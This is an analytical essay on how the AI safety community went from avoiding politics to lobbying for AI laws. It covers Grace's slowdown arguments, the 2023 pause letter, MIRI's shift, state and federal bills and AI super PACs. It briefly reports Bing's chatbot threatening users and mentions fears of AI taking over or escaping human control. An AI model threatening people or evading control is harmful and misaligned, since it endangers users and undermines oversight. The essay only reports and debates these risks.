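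Grace's examples of technologies that people had held back included nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and fracking. She wrote that the FDA had banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Rationalists had told such stories for years to show that regulators were harmful, but Grace used this one to show that regulators could stop something valuable. She added that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

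These examples are good evidence that not every profitable technology is inevitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, since few of the technologies seemed likely to give a country military superiority, and she chose cases where restraint had worked.

### When racing makes sense

Grace also questioned whether AI was an arms race at all. The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not let any team stop. Grace imagined two players who can each build a powerful AI or decline to. Each starts with ten units of wealth, and building costs one. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. A player's average result is then:

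| | Rival declines | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 | −6 |
| You decline | 0 | −10 |

The −1 is the average of gaining 10 − 1 = 9 and losing 10 + 1 = 11. Each player does best by copying the other, so if both decline, neither has a reason to change.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building too is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats −10 as long as *p* is below 90%. With these payoffs, a player should build whatever the rival does if *p* is below 45%, and should never build if *p* is above 90%. In between, a player should build only if it expects the rival to.

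Grace warned that the numbers were made up. Extinction is surely worse than losing one's wealth to a rival. If it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8%, but joining a rival who is already building is still worthwhile whenever the risk is below 90%. Treating extinction as a greater loss makes mutual restraint far more attractive, but gives neither side a reason to hold back alone. Countries would still have to convince each other that they had stopped, which takes diplomacy and inspection.

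In a more elaborate model, Grace let the players divide their effort between safety and speed, and let each benefit from half of the other's safety work. She found a case in which a player should put all its effort into safety, even though the rival was racing and the chance of doom was only 7%. This meant giving up any chance of winning, but making the likely winner safer was worth more.

### Shah and Brundage object

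Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave three reasons for not joining in:

1. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause in building the largest systems. When the pause ended, progress might jump, and a dangerous AI would find it easier to take over.
2. Restrictions would probably fall hardest on careful companies. Limits on "AGI companies" might restrict those with safety teams and miss those that said they were only making powerful tools.
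3. His own time was limited, and he thought he could do more good by helping developers use better safety methods.

Only a slowdown that also covered chips and algorithms would fully address the first of these. A government could address the second by regulating systems according to their computing power or abilities, whatever their makers call them. Shah said the third was specific to him, and it is not a reason for someone who is good at campaigning to do research instead.

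Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, agreed with many of Grace's points but thought she had grouped too many different things together. People were already moving researchers to safety work, agreeing on good practice and raising the alarm, and he wouldn't have called these things slowing down AI. He agreed that few people were trying to slow the rate of progress itself. He also doubted that delaying products would slow it, because other markets, such as video games, had paid for much of the improvement in chips. He thought companies could be much more careful without stopping all releases, and that they mainly lacked the good ideas and staff to do so.

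Brundage was right that these measures need separate arguments. Delaying the start of a training run, for instance, has different effects from delaying the release of a finished system. Grace evidently saw the difficulty, since she said the next spring, in the Hear This Idea episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, that she was still thinking about what a slowdown should look like.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

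OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay, and within two months the chatbot reportedly had 100 million users. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened some users and declared its love for another. Bing's behaviour changed some sceptics' minds, and *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post, argued that the safety community should be ready for the next such opportunity. Its writer had previously hoped to leave AI risk to the experts.

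On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Unlike FLI's 2015 letter, this one asked governments to act, by imposing a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause. Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year working on safety at OpenAI, sympathised with many of the letter's goals but declined to sign. In *AI safety* he explained that he was full of worry, but feared he was worrying about the wrong things.

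A week later Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down the largest training runs everywhere, indefinitely, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reporter asked about the article at the White House the next day. Yudkowsky meant the airstrikes as a way for states to enforce an international agreement, as they might against an illegal nuclear programme, but many readers took away only that he wanted to bomb data centres. A MIRI staff member who had helped edit the article later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake because it was so easy to misread.

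In April Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the field's largest funder, published 12 tentative ideas for American policy, giving officials specific proposals to read and criticise. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, tests by outsiders, reports of AI accidents, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He also suggested clarifying the liability of AI developers, which Flynn had considered unsettled in 2017.

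Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

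The statement's brevity let people who favored very different policies agree, but it also left unclear what they had agreed to. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and had second thoughts within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he wrote that he expected new dangers to become visible well before they were catastrophic, and told himself to stop signing group statements. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. But they also called 2023 the year the risk of extinction went mainstream, and noted that Downing Street and the White House had both taken it up.

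Pollsters began asking Americans about it. One result from the polling company YouGov, which appears among the posts in LessWrong's index *Public reactions to AI*, impressed campaigners, but the answers varied a good deal with the question:

| Pollster, 2023 | What people were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | How concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
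| YouGov, April | Whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development, in several wordings | 58–61% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, April | The same, in a wording it considered more neutral | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities, June | Whether they agreed with the extinction statement | 59% agreed |

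Most people will agree with a warning signed by famous scientists, but that doesn't mean it will affect how they vote. In a survey that iamasockpuppet had cited the year before, at most 1% of Americans named advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem. Still, the level of agreement with the warning contradicted the old belief that ordinary people would find the danger too strange to take seriously.

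The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no binding limits, but its signatories had acknowledged a danger that Yudkowsky, ten years earlier, had thought was too hard for governments to grasp.

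### Evidence, arguments and demand

Barnett thought recent advances in language models had caused most of this, rather than any special effort by effective altruists. The timing supports his view, as does Hinton's account. Hinton said he had believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away until the new systems changed his mind. But people in AI safety had already seen much of this evidence. OpenAI's GPT-3 impressed many of them in 2020, and hardly any of them started lobbying. In August 2022, Scott Alexander still advised against turning against the companies.

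New arguments explain some of the change. Grace had spent much of 2022 discussing a slowdown with colleagues and thought they were coming round to her view, so the shift began before ChatGPT. But few of her points were wholly new. Holden Karnofsky, for example, had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that societies sometimes hold back dangerous technologies. Her essay's main effect was probably to make it respectable to discuss slowing AI down, which people around her had treated as almost taboo.

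The third cause was that journalists, voters and officials had started asking questions. This matters most for people like Muehlhauser, who were still uncertain about policies. By his reasoning in 2020, a larger likely benefit can justify a risky proposal, and the benefit is larger when legislators are looking for ideas. Staying silent to avoid drawing governments' attention to AI also made less sense once they had noticed it. A reader of Barnett's post blamed the earlier neglect on libertarian attitudes and on Yudkowsky's "Politics is the Mind-Killer". Those attitudes persisted in 2023, but politicians were going to act regardless of what rationalists thought of politics.

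ChatGPT produced both new evidence and new demand, so nobody can measure exactly how much each contributed. But the long delay after GPT-3 suggests that the demand mattered more than the evidence to many insiders.

### MIRI becomes a campaigner

MIRI also had reason to change because its research had gone badly. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main line of work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably not survive, in a post that AI Impacts quotes in the notes to Grace's essay. He still didn't think getting people to listen would solve the problem. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

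That June he added that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. His article in Time the next March asked governments to attempt something close to such a halt. He had given up the local strategy he favoured in 2008 for one that needs nearly everyone to comply, and he now hoped states would enforce it by law.

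MIRI took longer to reorganise. Later in 2023 a staff member told a LessWrong reader that the institute was unlikely to create a policy division, partly because its status as an American charity limited how much it could spend on such work. It preferred to advise allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington. But that December MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a forum on catastrophic AI risks that Senator Chuck Schumer organised for his colleagues.

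In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI would now put policy and public communication before research. His main reasons were that MIRI thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and officials had been more willing to listen in 2023 than it had expected. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until someone knew how to make it safe. It hired a team to study how governments could verify such an agreement, and its remaining researchers on the mathematical theory of agents left that year.

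In its unusually blunt communications plan of May 2024, MIRI said it would tell policymakers, their advisers and the public that it wanted the world to shut down frontier AI development. Some people in Washington had softened their message to seem reasonable, and MIRI refused to do the same. But it left protests and grassroots organising to others, because it thought it was better at writing and explaining.

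In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller, and two months later MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty to limit the training of advanced AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, repeats much of Yudkowsky and Soares's old pessimism. They call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses, and fear that governments would handle a clear warning about AI as badly as they handled COVID-19. Soares had used the pandemic in 2022 to argue that people should not count on governments. He and Yudkowsky now conclude that people must start organising before a warning comes, so that somebody is ready to use it.

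## What advocacy achieved and provoked after 2023

The early community expected campaigns for AI laws to fail because politicians would ignore them or handle them badly. Many also feared that campaigning would provoke rich opponents, make AI a partisan issue or start an AI race. In 2024, people who worried about AGI began lobbying legislatures in earnest. By December 2026, they had won laws in three large states but nothing comparable in Congress. AI companies and investors were by then spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

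### A veto in California and the law that followed

California's SB 1047 was the AI safety community's first serious attempt at legislation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024, and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them if a model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

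OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models could also be dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability.

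In 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian expected Congress to pay attention to AI only once, which would make any wasted effort hard to recover from. California's legislature returned to the subject within months of the veto, though the campaigners lost a year and the strictest parts of their bill. This is good evidence that a large legislature will act on catastrophic AI risk, even in the state where most of the companies have their headquarters. It also suggests that the industry can still stop the parts that would cost it most.

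New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating it down to something close to California's law. As The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law relies mainly on publicity, since the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the threshold.

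Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. A similar requirement had failed with California's SB 1047 less than two years earlier. This might reassure people who had worried in 2017 about locking in the wrong law, because states can copy a modest law and strengthen it as they learn.

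CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. But none of the three state laws stops a company from building anything. The laws are a real achievement for someone who thinks openness will lead to better decisions, but a very small one for MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt.

### Congress moves from statements to bills

Politicians in Washington have talked about AI much more than they have legislated on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That week Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

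By December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared for Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
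|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirements | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding standards, and liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties |
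| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. In 2022, Katja Grace found that suggesting slowing AI down was almost taboo among her colleagues. Four years later, members of both parties were sponsoring a proposal that would let the government do so.

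But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Members of Congress can also introduce a bill knowing it will never pass. The early AI safety community feared that legislators would find such ideas too strange to put their names to. The three proposals show that this is no longer true, but they don't yet show that Congress will restrain an industry this rich.

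It is also hard to say how much of the change advocates caused. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. White House officials had dismissed AI's national security risks for months, and the announcement changed what they said and did. That fits the view that governments respond to what a technology can do and largely ignore people who warn about it.

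Advocates had demands ready when officials became interested. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. FLI and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The early AI safety community had no such allies and had hardly looked for any.

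### The order that one party made and the other revoked

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the best evidence for the pessimists about advocacy. It was the first big federal success for people worried about advanced AI, and President Trump revoked it within 15 months. Some members of the community think the order also did harm. They say Republicans had been fairly neutral about AI safety and turned against it because a Democratic administration had adopted it.

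The executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, disagreed in 2025. Republican staff had told him they were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to see what the new administration wanted. He blamed the advocates' use of an executive order, which can't have sponsors from both parties. He thought going around Congress had made it harder to pass the stronger rules that would have to follow. Others answered that an order was the only quick option because Congress had seemed unlikely to act soon.

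Later events support the director's view of Republicans. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's pre-release approval system as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had also given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. So the order didn't permanently turn Republicans against safety measures, though Mythos may have done more than any advocate to renew their support.

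### Ten years, three years, none

Advocates' success in the states gave companies a reason to ask Washington to preempt, or override, state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* counts the campaign against it among the AI safety field's most influential work and says the campaign relied on philanthropic support. The campaign can't have been the only cause of the moratorium's defeat, since state governors, attorneys general and child safety groups also fought it, and the vote suggests that few senators needed much persuading by the end.

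Supporters of preemption tried again that winter through the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill without preemption, though Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the bill included provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess AI. On 11 December, a few days before the Senate's final vote, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

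In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, published the next attempt at preemption, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, regulated the most advanced models nationally. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the preemption.

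Seven weeks later the two introduced the part about advanced AI as the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, expressed amazement at the speed. Trahan's revised version, like the other two federal proposals, would not preempt stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Preemption may therefore have attracted the Republicans, and dropping it protects state laws but perhaps makes a bill less likely to pass.

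Advocates had feared that pushing for laws would provoke one that made things worse, and this dispute is the closest they have come to that outcome. A ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, would have left advocates worse off than if they had never started. The ban failed, but the companies can keep trying until one passes.

### Super PACs

Scott Alexander warned in 2015 that political donations, unlike donations to fight malaria, attract opposing money. AI safety largely avoided this problem while nobody in politics cared about it. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network favors light regulation and a single set of national rules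 in place of state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that industry-backed super PACs also meant to punish legislators who push state rules.

A rival network called Public First appeared a few months later, with significant backing from Anthropic, to support stronger safeguards. Counts of the money differ because some cover gifts and others cover spending:

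- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections. This includes Anthropic's money as well as OpenAI's.
- AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
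- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, on a single candidate.

That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, by Stan's slightly higher count. Bores came second in the June primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without replacing him with an opponent of regulation. Even so, a legislator in another state might conclude that writing an AI law can end a career.

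The super PACs then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance experts told him the companies had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. The most the industry spent on a close race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

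These results don't show that voters want rules on AGI. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost, which suggests a bad year for Republicans. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or their electricity bills. White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency super PACs, which use the same methods, had gained much of their influence from legislators' fear of them. They can make legislators fear them again in a later election, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million.

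Alexander was right that campaigning would attract opposing money, but he didn't foresee that an AI company would pay for so much of the safety side's work. In July 2026, Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. This funding lets safety advocates compete with the industry, but also makes them partly dependent on a company they want the government to regulate.

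### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress directly about catastrophic AI risk, ran out of money and closed in 2025, while the super PACs had more than they could usefully spend. Over two years, it had held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings. It had also written a model law that combined licences for advanced AI, independent auditors, stricter liability and emergency powers.

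The centre's former staff admit they don't really know how much difference it made. They point to three draft bills that legislators' offices changed at its suggestion, for instance by giving a safety office more power, and to about a dozen bills it endorsed. By December 2026, each of the four main elements of its model law appeared in at least one proposal before Congress. There is no evidence that the sponsors took them from the centre, but people who had called such a law hopelessly ambitious had underestimated what legislators would soon propose.

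The centre hired too quickly, some employees didn't suit their jobs, and two founding members left early after disagreements about its direction. Several people familiar with the funders said these problems explained most of its trouble raising money. But a former employee who asked around while writing a defence of the centre met nobody who thought it had done more harm than good. A sympathetic questioner is unlikely to hear the harshest criticism. Still, two years of blunt lobbying, which was supposed to be dangerous, produced no obvious disaster.

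The executive director thought the field had too many researchers and too few advocates. He estimated that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. A colleague thought five to one was more realistic. In the director's view, the main obstacle was that companies profit from releasing AI early while everyone else bears much of the risk. He thought more research would not change that, so most of the field's staff should work on persuasion.

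The ratio depends on whom he counted. A RAND researcher who sends a draft licensing plan to 40 congressional staff is a researcher by job title but close to a lobbyist in practice. Still, researchers greatly outnumbered advocates two years after many in the field had decided that governments were ready to listen, which shows that the field kept its habits from 2017 after the argument for them no longer held. A ratio of three to one does not show that the next advocate would do more good than the next researcher.

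A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team gave a different account in late 2024, before the centre closed. The staff member wrote that the foundation's own staff spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and that it still put most of its money into training and basic research because of its long-standing uncertainty. The staff member also warned that outsiders usually guessed wrong about why the foundation had turned someone down.

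The foundation was looking for groups that could talk to conservatives, and said it could find money for them but had trouble finding good ones. Its main donor, Good Ventures, had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. Critics replied that such signals discourage people from starting conservative groups. American tax law is another obstacle, because donors can't deduct gifts to organisations that exist mainly to lobby, and many foundations can't make such gifts at all.

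Defenders of the funders also argue that a clumsy advocacy group might use up the little time a congressional office has for AI, and that a partisan one might set a whole party against safety. The centre's supporters answered that a staff member who becomes interested at one meeting is more likely to accept the next, and that AI was entering party politics regardless of what safety advocates did. The first answer is plausible but rests on a few anecdotes. The second has become much stronger since the companies began paying for election advertisements.

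### Is political will the bottleneck?

In the summer of 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argued that the world already knew of many useful precautions but lacked the will to adopt them. He admitted that he had an interest in this conclusion, because his organisation tries to persuade officials to act. Most senior officials he met had never seriously discussed losing control of AI. He thought one conversation would achieve almost nothing, and that officials needed to hear the same message several times from independent people.

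*Best practices already exist*, a later defence of his argument, explains that he was criticising companies and governments for skipping even cheap measures, not claiming that anyone knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Anthropic scored only 35% in one organisation's ratings of how companies manage risk, and no country yet requires firms that sell custom-made DNA to check what they are making.

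He counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and said the number was doubling about every five and a half months. That rate can't describe the whole period, because growing from five members to 40 in about 40 months means doubling every 13 months. But even the slower rate contradicts the old belief that politicians couldn't grasp the subject. The 40 make up about 7% of Congress, and by his count only about three had pressed for serious measures.

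He also conceded that Mythos may have done more to make politicians aware of AI than all the campaign groups combined. In his experience, though, it alarmed officials only about hacking. A frightening event can get a minister's attention, but somebody still has to explain what else the same technology might do. This supports campaigning before a crisis, as Yudkowsky and Soares now recommend. It also suggests why advocates achieved so little with the same message in 2024.

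He aimed much of his criticism at his own side. About ten civil society groups, most of which take catastrophic risk seriously, had written a joint statement for an international consultation. It named no risks, because the groups feared officials would stop reading if it did. He declined to sign it. Advocates who hide their main worry can win a recommendation that nobody in government understands well enough to defend later.

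### Those who still favour restraint

Several people who take AI risk seriously, or at least know the arguments well, still think advocacy is a mistake. In "AI Regulation is Unsafe" (2024), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that governments have little reason to care about long-term global dangers and strong reasons to want powerful AI for themselves. He concluded that involving them would speed up the most dangerous uses and hold back the beneficial ones. Nuclear technology fits this pattern rather well, since governments built thousands of warheads and made power stations very expensive.

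The best reply is that governments have already involved themselves. By 2025 the American military was signing contracts with the leading AI companies, without any prompting from safety advocates. Tabarrok also thought that no government would consider rules against AI escaping human control. Legislators have now proposed such rules in the SAFE AI Act, but the act is still a draft, while the military contracts have already been signed.

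The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a more detailed case in "Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk" (2023), which describes four ways a rule could backfire:

- It makes companies spend their safety effort on the wrong problem.
- It favours whatever officials can easily see and measure over what matters.
- If it is strict, work moves beyond the regulator's reach.
- It strengthens the big companies that are advancing AI fastest, because they can best afford to comply.

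The Center for AI Policy had tried to guard against most of these. Its model law would have set up an office to keep the technical thresholds up to date, required the regulator to publish every exemption it granted, and let citizens challenge its decisions. The director doubted that companies paying California rents and taxes would move abroad to avoid an audit. He estimated the cost to the industry at about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. He argued that a developer able to spend $1 billion on computing power could also afford $1 million for an auditor. The state laws mostly avoid the fourth problem because they burden only large developers. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act is more vulnerable, because companies that already have licences will want the standard for new ones to be high.

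The director also compared costs and benefits. If a law has a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is valued at $1 million, the law is worth 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1 million = $1 trillion, about a thousand times its yearly cost to the industry. This calculation leaves out 1a3orn's worry that a law could also do harm. If the law had an equal chance of causing a disaster of the same size, its expected benefit would be zero. The director therefore needs a reason to think the law is more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one, and such a reason is easier to give for an audit than for a ban.

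Nora Belrose and Rohin Shah criticized campaigns for a pause in 2023. Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that safety researchers learn by working with each new generation of models and would learn much less during a pause. She also expected that China would not join, and both critics feared that progress would jump when a pause ended. These are serious objections to a sudden stop by one country. They apply less to a limit on how fast abilities may grow, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, because researchers would still get new models to study and would have more time with each.

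Mikhail Samin, who shares MIRI's view of the danger, warned that advocating a pause might do more harm than good if campaigners didn't explain the risk of extinction. Officials who support a rule for some other reason may write it in a way that misses the main danger. They may also learn only that AI is powerful, which is the old concern about attention hazards. He therefore called for franker advocacy rather than silence or a softer message. The head of CeSIA, who regretted removing the page about risks from his think tank's website, had already come to much the same conclusion.

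Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, may be today's most influential defender of restraint in regulating AI. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks the American government is too incompetent and self-interested to be trusted with early, heavy regulation, and that bad rules would be hard to remove. His critics say he is comfortable waiting only because he thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

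Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, but that its lasting harm would be as bad as adding one percentage point to that risk. If the risk is 50%, the law removes five points and is well worth having. If the risk is 2%, the law removes only 0.2 points and does five times as much harm as good. The harm and benefit are equal at a risk of 10%. Ball and his critics could therefore agree about how badly governments behave and still disagree about whether to lobby them. A high estimate of the risk doesn't answer 1a3orn's objection, however, because a law that makes catastrophe more likely does the most damage when the stakes are highest.

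## What the years of restraint cost or saved

Many of the people who worried about AGI before 2023 disagree about what they should have done at the time. Anyone who thinks restraint did harm has to name something people could have asked for between 2015 and 2022, who would have asked for it, and what would probably have followed, but few of the people who argue about it do all three.

### Caught without a plan

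In 2023 the LessWrong reader Ras1513 complained in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* that the community had no plans for the day when the public became interested, though Ras1513 did not think it should have campaigned in 2010. According to the post, the community had no media training, no explanations for people with different levels of education, and few funded advocates or political contacts. Ras1513 thought training people for politics would have been much easier than training alignment researchers, and pointed to the Federalist Society, which a few American law students started in 1982 and whose members went on to fill much of the judiciary. But one of the two main American parties already wanted judges like the society's members, while neither party wanted anything in particular done about AGI.

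Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that he had expected AI safety to become mainstream slowly, with the community asking for more as it convinced more people. He said that if he had foreseen how suddenly things would change, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance. He still thought his own plan, to advise important decision-makers from inside a company, had worked fairly well.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, guessed in 2022 that interest in the subject would surge, partly because he expected language models to start threatening Google's search business, and partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party were becoming anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work to write for wider audiences, and held one paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. In May 2023 his organisation published the statement on extinction risk from AI, which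 many famous people signed. About a year of preparation by a small group therefore seems to have been quite valuable.

### Ngo and a former pessimist

In late 2023, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, commented on the exchange about honesty between habryka and OliviaJ. He thought "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, as he and others had told them at the time. He wanted them to learn more from the mistake than they seemed to be learning, and to trust their own theories less, especially about sudden jumps in AI's abilities. He also thought people in Washington had been too slow after ChatGPT to say openly that AI might take over.

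In the same comment, though, Ngo wrote that the new interest in regulation probably wasn't feasible until after ChatGPT, because people take the risk seriously only when they take AGI seriously. If he was right, pessimism left the community less prepared but didn't block any laws that could have passed in 2019.

The rationalist who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 answered him. He admitted that he had been wrong to believe, on Yudkowsky's word, that people would never find any development more alarming than business as usual. He resolved to treat Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works as hypotheses unless a clear model supported them. But he basically stood by his old objection that he knew of no policy that would help. He also thought it too early to say how much pessimism had been right, because governments were still pretty likely to do something catastrophically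 counterproductive within a few years. Three years later, it is hard to point to an AI policy that has clearly had such an effect, though Congress came close to forbidding states to regulate AI for a decade.

By 2026 Ngo had come to think the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had captured AI safety. He included himself, because fear of offending OpenAI's executives had governed much of what he did there between 2021 and 2024. In *What just happened?*, a series of posts begun in 2026, he described how alignment researchers had helped the three leading companies build more powerful AI in the name of safety. On this account, people who had given up on governments put their hopes in companies and lost the freedom to criticise them.

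Readers of *What just happened?* asked what it was comparing this history with. One suggested that improving AI had been easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to AGI would inevitably lead some people to race towards it. If so, there may have been no better course, and it wasn't clear that anyone had made a mistake. Another thought the right course had been obvious, and simple enough for a five-year-old to understand, which was to say true things, not hide your views, and not found companies that make AI more powerful. That advice would have ruled out much of what the community did, but we can't tell from it how a legislature would have responded to the truth in 2018.

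### The missing coalition

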